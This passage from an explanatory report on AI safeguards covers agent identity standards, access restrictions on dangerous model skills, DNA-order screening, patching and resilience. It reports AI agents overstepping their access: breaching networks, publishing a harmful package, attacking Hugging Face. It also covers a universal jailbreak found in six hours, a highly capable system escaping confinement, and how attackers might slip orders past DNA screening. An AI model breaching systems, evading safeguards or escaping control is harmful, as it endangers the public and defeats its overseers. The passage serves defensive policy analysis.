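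Standards for digital identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues such identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this with website security, where the free service Let's Encrypt made encrypted connections nearly universal. The open internet also has no circuit breaker that works across companies, and nobody can monitor the whole population of agents. Tomašev and colleagues' plan therefore looks feasible for a closed marketplace but far from ready for the open internet, where a patchwork AGI could form without an owner.

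There may still be time to build this infrastructure. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents from different parts of their business, although coding assistants often used several agents at once. The framework recommends building shared controls early, because adding them once huge numbers of agents are in use would be expensive or impossible.

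### Restricting access to dangerous skills

If the danger comes from a few specialised skills, a developer can keep most of a model available and restrict only those skills. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the public version refused dangerous hacking requests, while vetted users could use more of its abilities. Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview and didn't release it to the public.

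AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that, in further testing, the final safeguards blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that testers had verified. AISI couldn't properly check this because it was unable to test the final version. Needing six hours of expert work would probably deter a casual attacker but not a foreign intelligence agency. OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts, which might catch an attacker who got past the refusals.

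Restricting access to a model may only delay the spread of a skill such as hacking. Transformer reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind the leading models. DeepSeek lets people download its models and run them on their own computers, where it can't monitor requests or ban users. If hacking ability spreads at about the same pace as overall performance, restricting a leading model gives defenders three to six months to prepare, which could be very valuable if they use the time to fix their software.

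These restrictions apply only to customers, so they wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A developer has to protect its internal systems at least as carefully as its public ones.

### Screening DNA orders

Screening DNA orders would help even if attackers obtained an unrestricted model, because they would still need physical DNA. The patched screening software still missed about 3% of redesigned harmful proteins. If misses were random, someone who ordered 20 different versions would have a 46% chance of getting at least one past the software. But they would face, on average, about 32 rejections before the first success. If companies shared their alerts, they would have many chances to call the police before then.

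However, the misses may not be random, because an attacker with the same software could choose versions it was likely to miss, although those versions might not work. An attacker could also order from a company that didn't screen at all. If 90% of companies used the improved software, it would catch about 87% of harmful orders from people who chose a company at random, and none from people who knew which companies didn't screen. Getting the last few companies to screen may therefore be worth more than improving the software from 97% to 99%.

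### Faster patching and wider resilience

Software companies regularly publish fixes for security flaws, and attackers can study a fix to learn how to exploit computers that don't yet have it. Suppose a serious flaw turns up every ten days and attackers start work when the fix appears. The average number of flaws they can exploit at any moment depends on both sides' speed:

| Time the company takes to install a fix | Attackers need 5 days | Attackers using AI need 1 day |
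|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.5 flaws | 2.9 flaws |
| 7 days | 0.2 flaws | 0.6 flaws |

AI makes little difference to a slow company, which was already badly exposed. It triples the exposure of a fast company, but the fast company is still much safer than the slow one was before attackers had AI. The example leaves out flaws that attackers discover before a fix exists.

Patching has limits, as GPT-6 Astra's success against AISI's hardened network showed, so organisations also need people or software that can detect intruders. Two real incidents in 2026 give some evidence that detection works. A public registry removed Claude Mythos 5's harmful package, and Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents. Both responses came after the agents had done some damage, but they prevented more.

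Resilience reduces the harm from attacks that succeed. For example, a water company with a 10% chance each year of an attack that would shut it down for 30 days would lose an average of three days of service a year. Better security that halved the chance of an attack would reduce this to a day and a half. Backup controls that let staff restore the water in two days would reduce it to about five hours. The backups would also help after a flood or an ordinary software failure.

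The same reasoning supports rapid tests and factories that can quickly switch to new vaccines. It is weaker for catastrophes people couldn't recover from, such as an AI taking control of the army, because safeguards like backup generators would do little to help at that point.

### If the assumption about danger is wrong

Some of these measures are useful whatever makes AI dangerous, while others could waste money or even increase the risk.

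| Safeguard | Progress so far | If the danger lies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Compute caps | Proposed | They delay useful large models and miss dangerous small ones |
| Strict liability for systems with all three properties | Proposed | It encourages companies to build narrow systems that may be dangerous |
| Scientist AI | Theory, with part of the design unfinished | Attackers could use its predictions if they removed the guardrail |
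| Four-layer network controls | Mostly undeveloped | They add costs and create a central target |
| Restricted access | In use, with incomplete outside tests | It can keep useful tools from defenders |
| DNA screening | In use and tested on computers | It affects only biological threats |
| Patching and backups | In use, but often slow or patchy | They still protect against criminals and accidents |

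Aguirre's advice conflicts most clearly with the theory of patchwork AGI. He wants companies to build limited tools and combine them into highly general and capable systems, with people closely involved. Tomašev and colleagues fear much the same combination when people do not control it. If they are right, Aguirre's plan is safe only while people keep making the important decisions, and competition could push companies to remove people from the process because they are slow. His liability rules would also reward narrow systems, which is a mistake if a specialised tool can design a pandemic virus.

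Scientist AI would help with more than one kind of danger, because a good Predictor could warn about harmful actions by a single AGI, a group of agents or a simple program connected to a weapon. But a terrorist could also use it by supplying the goals it lacks. Its developers would therefore have to protect it from theft and restrict some of its answers, as they would with any AI with expert knowledge of virology.

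The measures that make sense under all four positions are mostly old ideas from computer security. Developers can give each system only the access it needs, keep records it can't alter, and make sure people can stop it. Cutting off accidental internet access would have prevented the breaches in Anthropic's tests, whether or not the models were general. Limiting access would also keep a missile-warning program from launching anything.

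People who fear general intelligence have good reason to think these precautions are not enough. A system much more capable than its overseers might find a weakness in its confinement or persuade someone to release it. A compute cap aims to prevent such a system from being built, so people would never have to outwit it. But a cap would have serious downsides if the fear was mistaken, and it could fail if a rival country ignored it.

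Aguirre accepts that waiting would delay some cures for disease. He still thinks waiting is the better choice, because people could lift a cap once they knew how to build AGI safely, but they might never regain control of an AI once they lost it.
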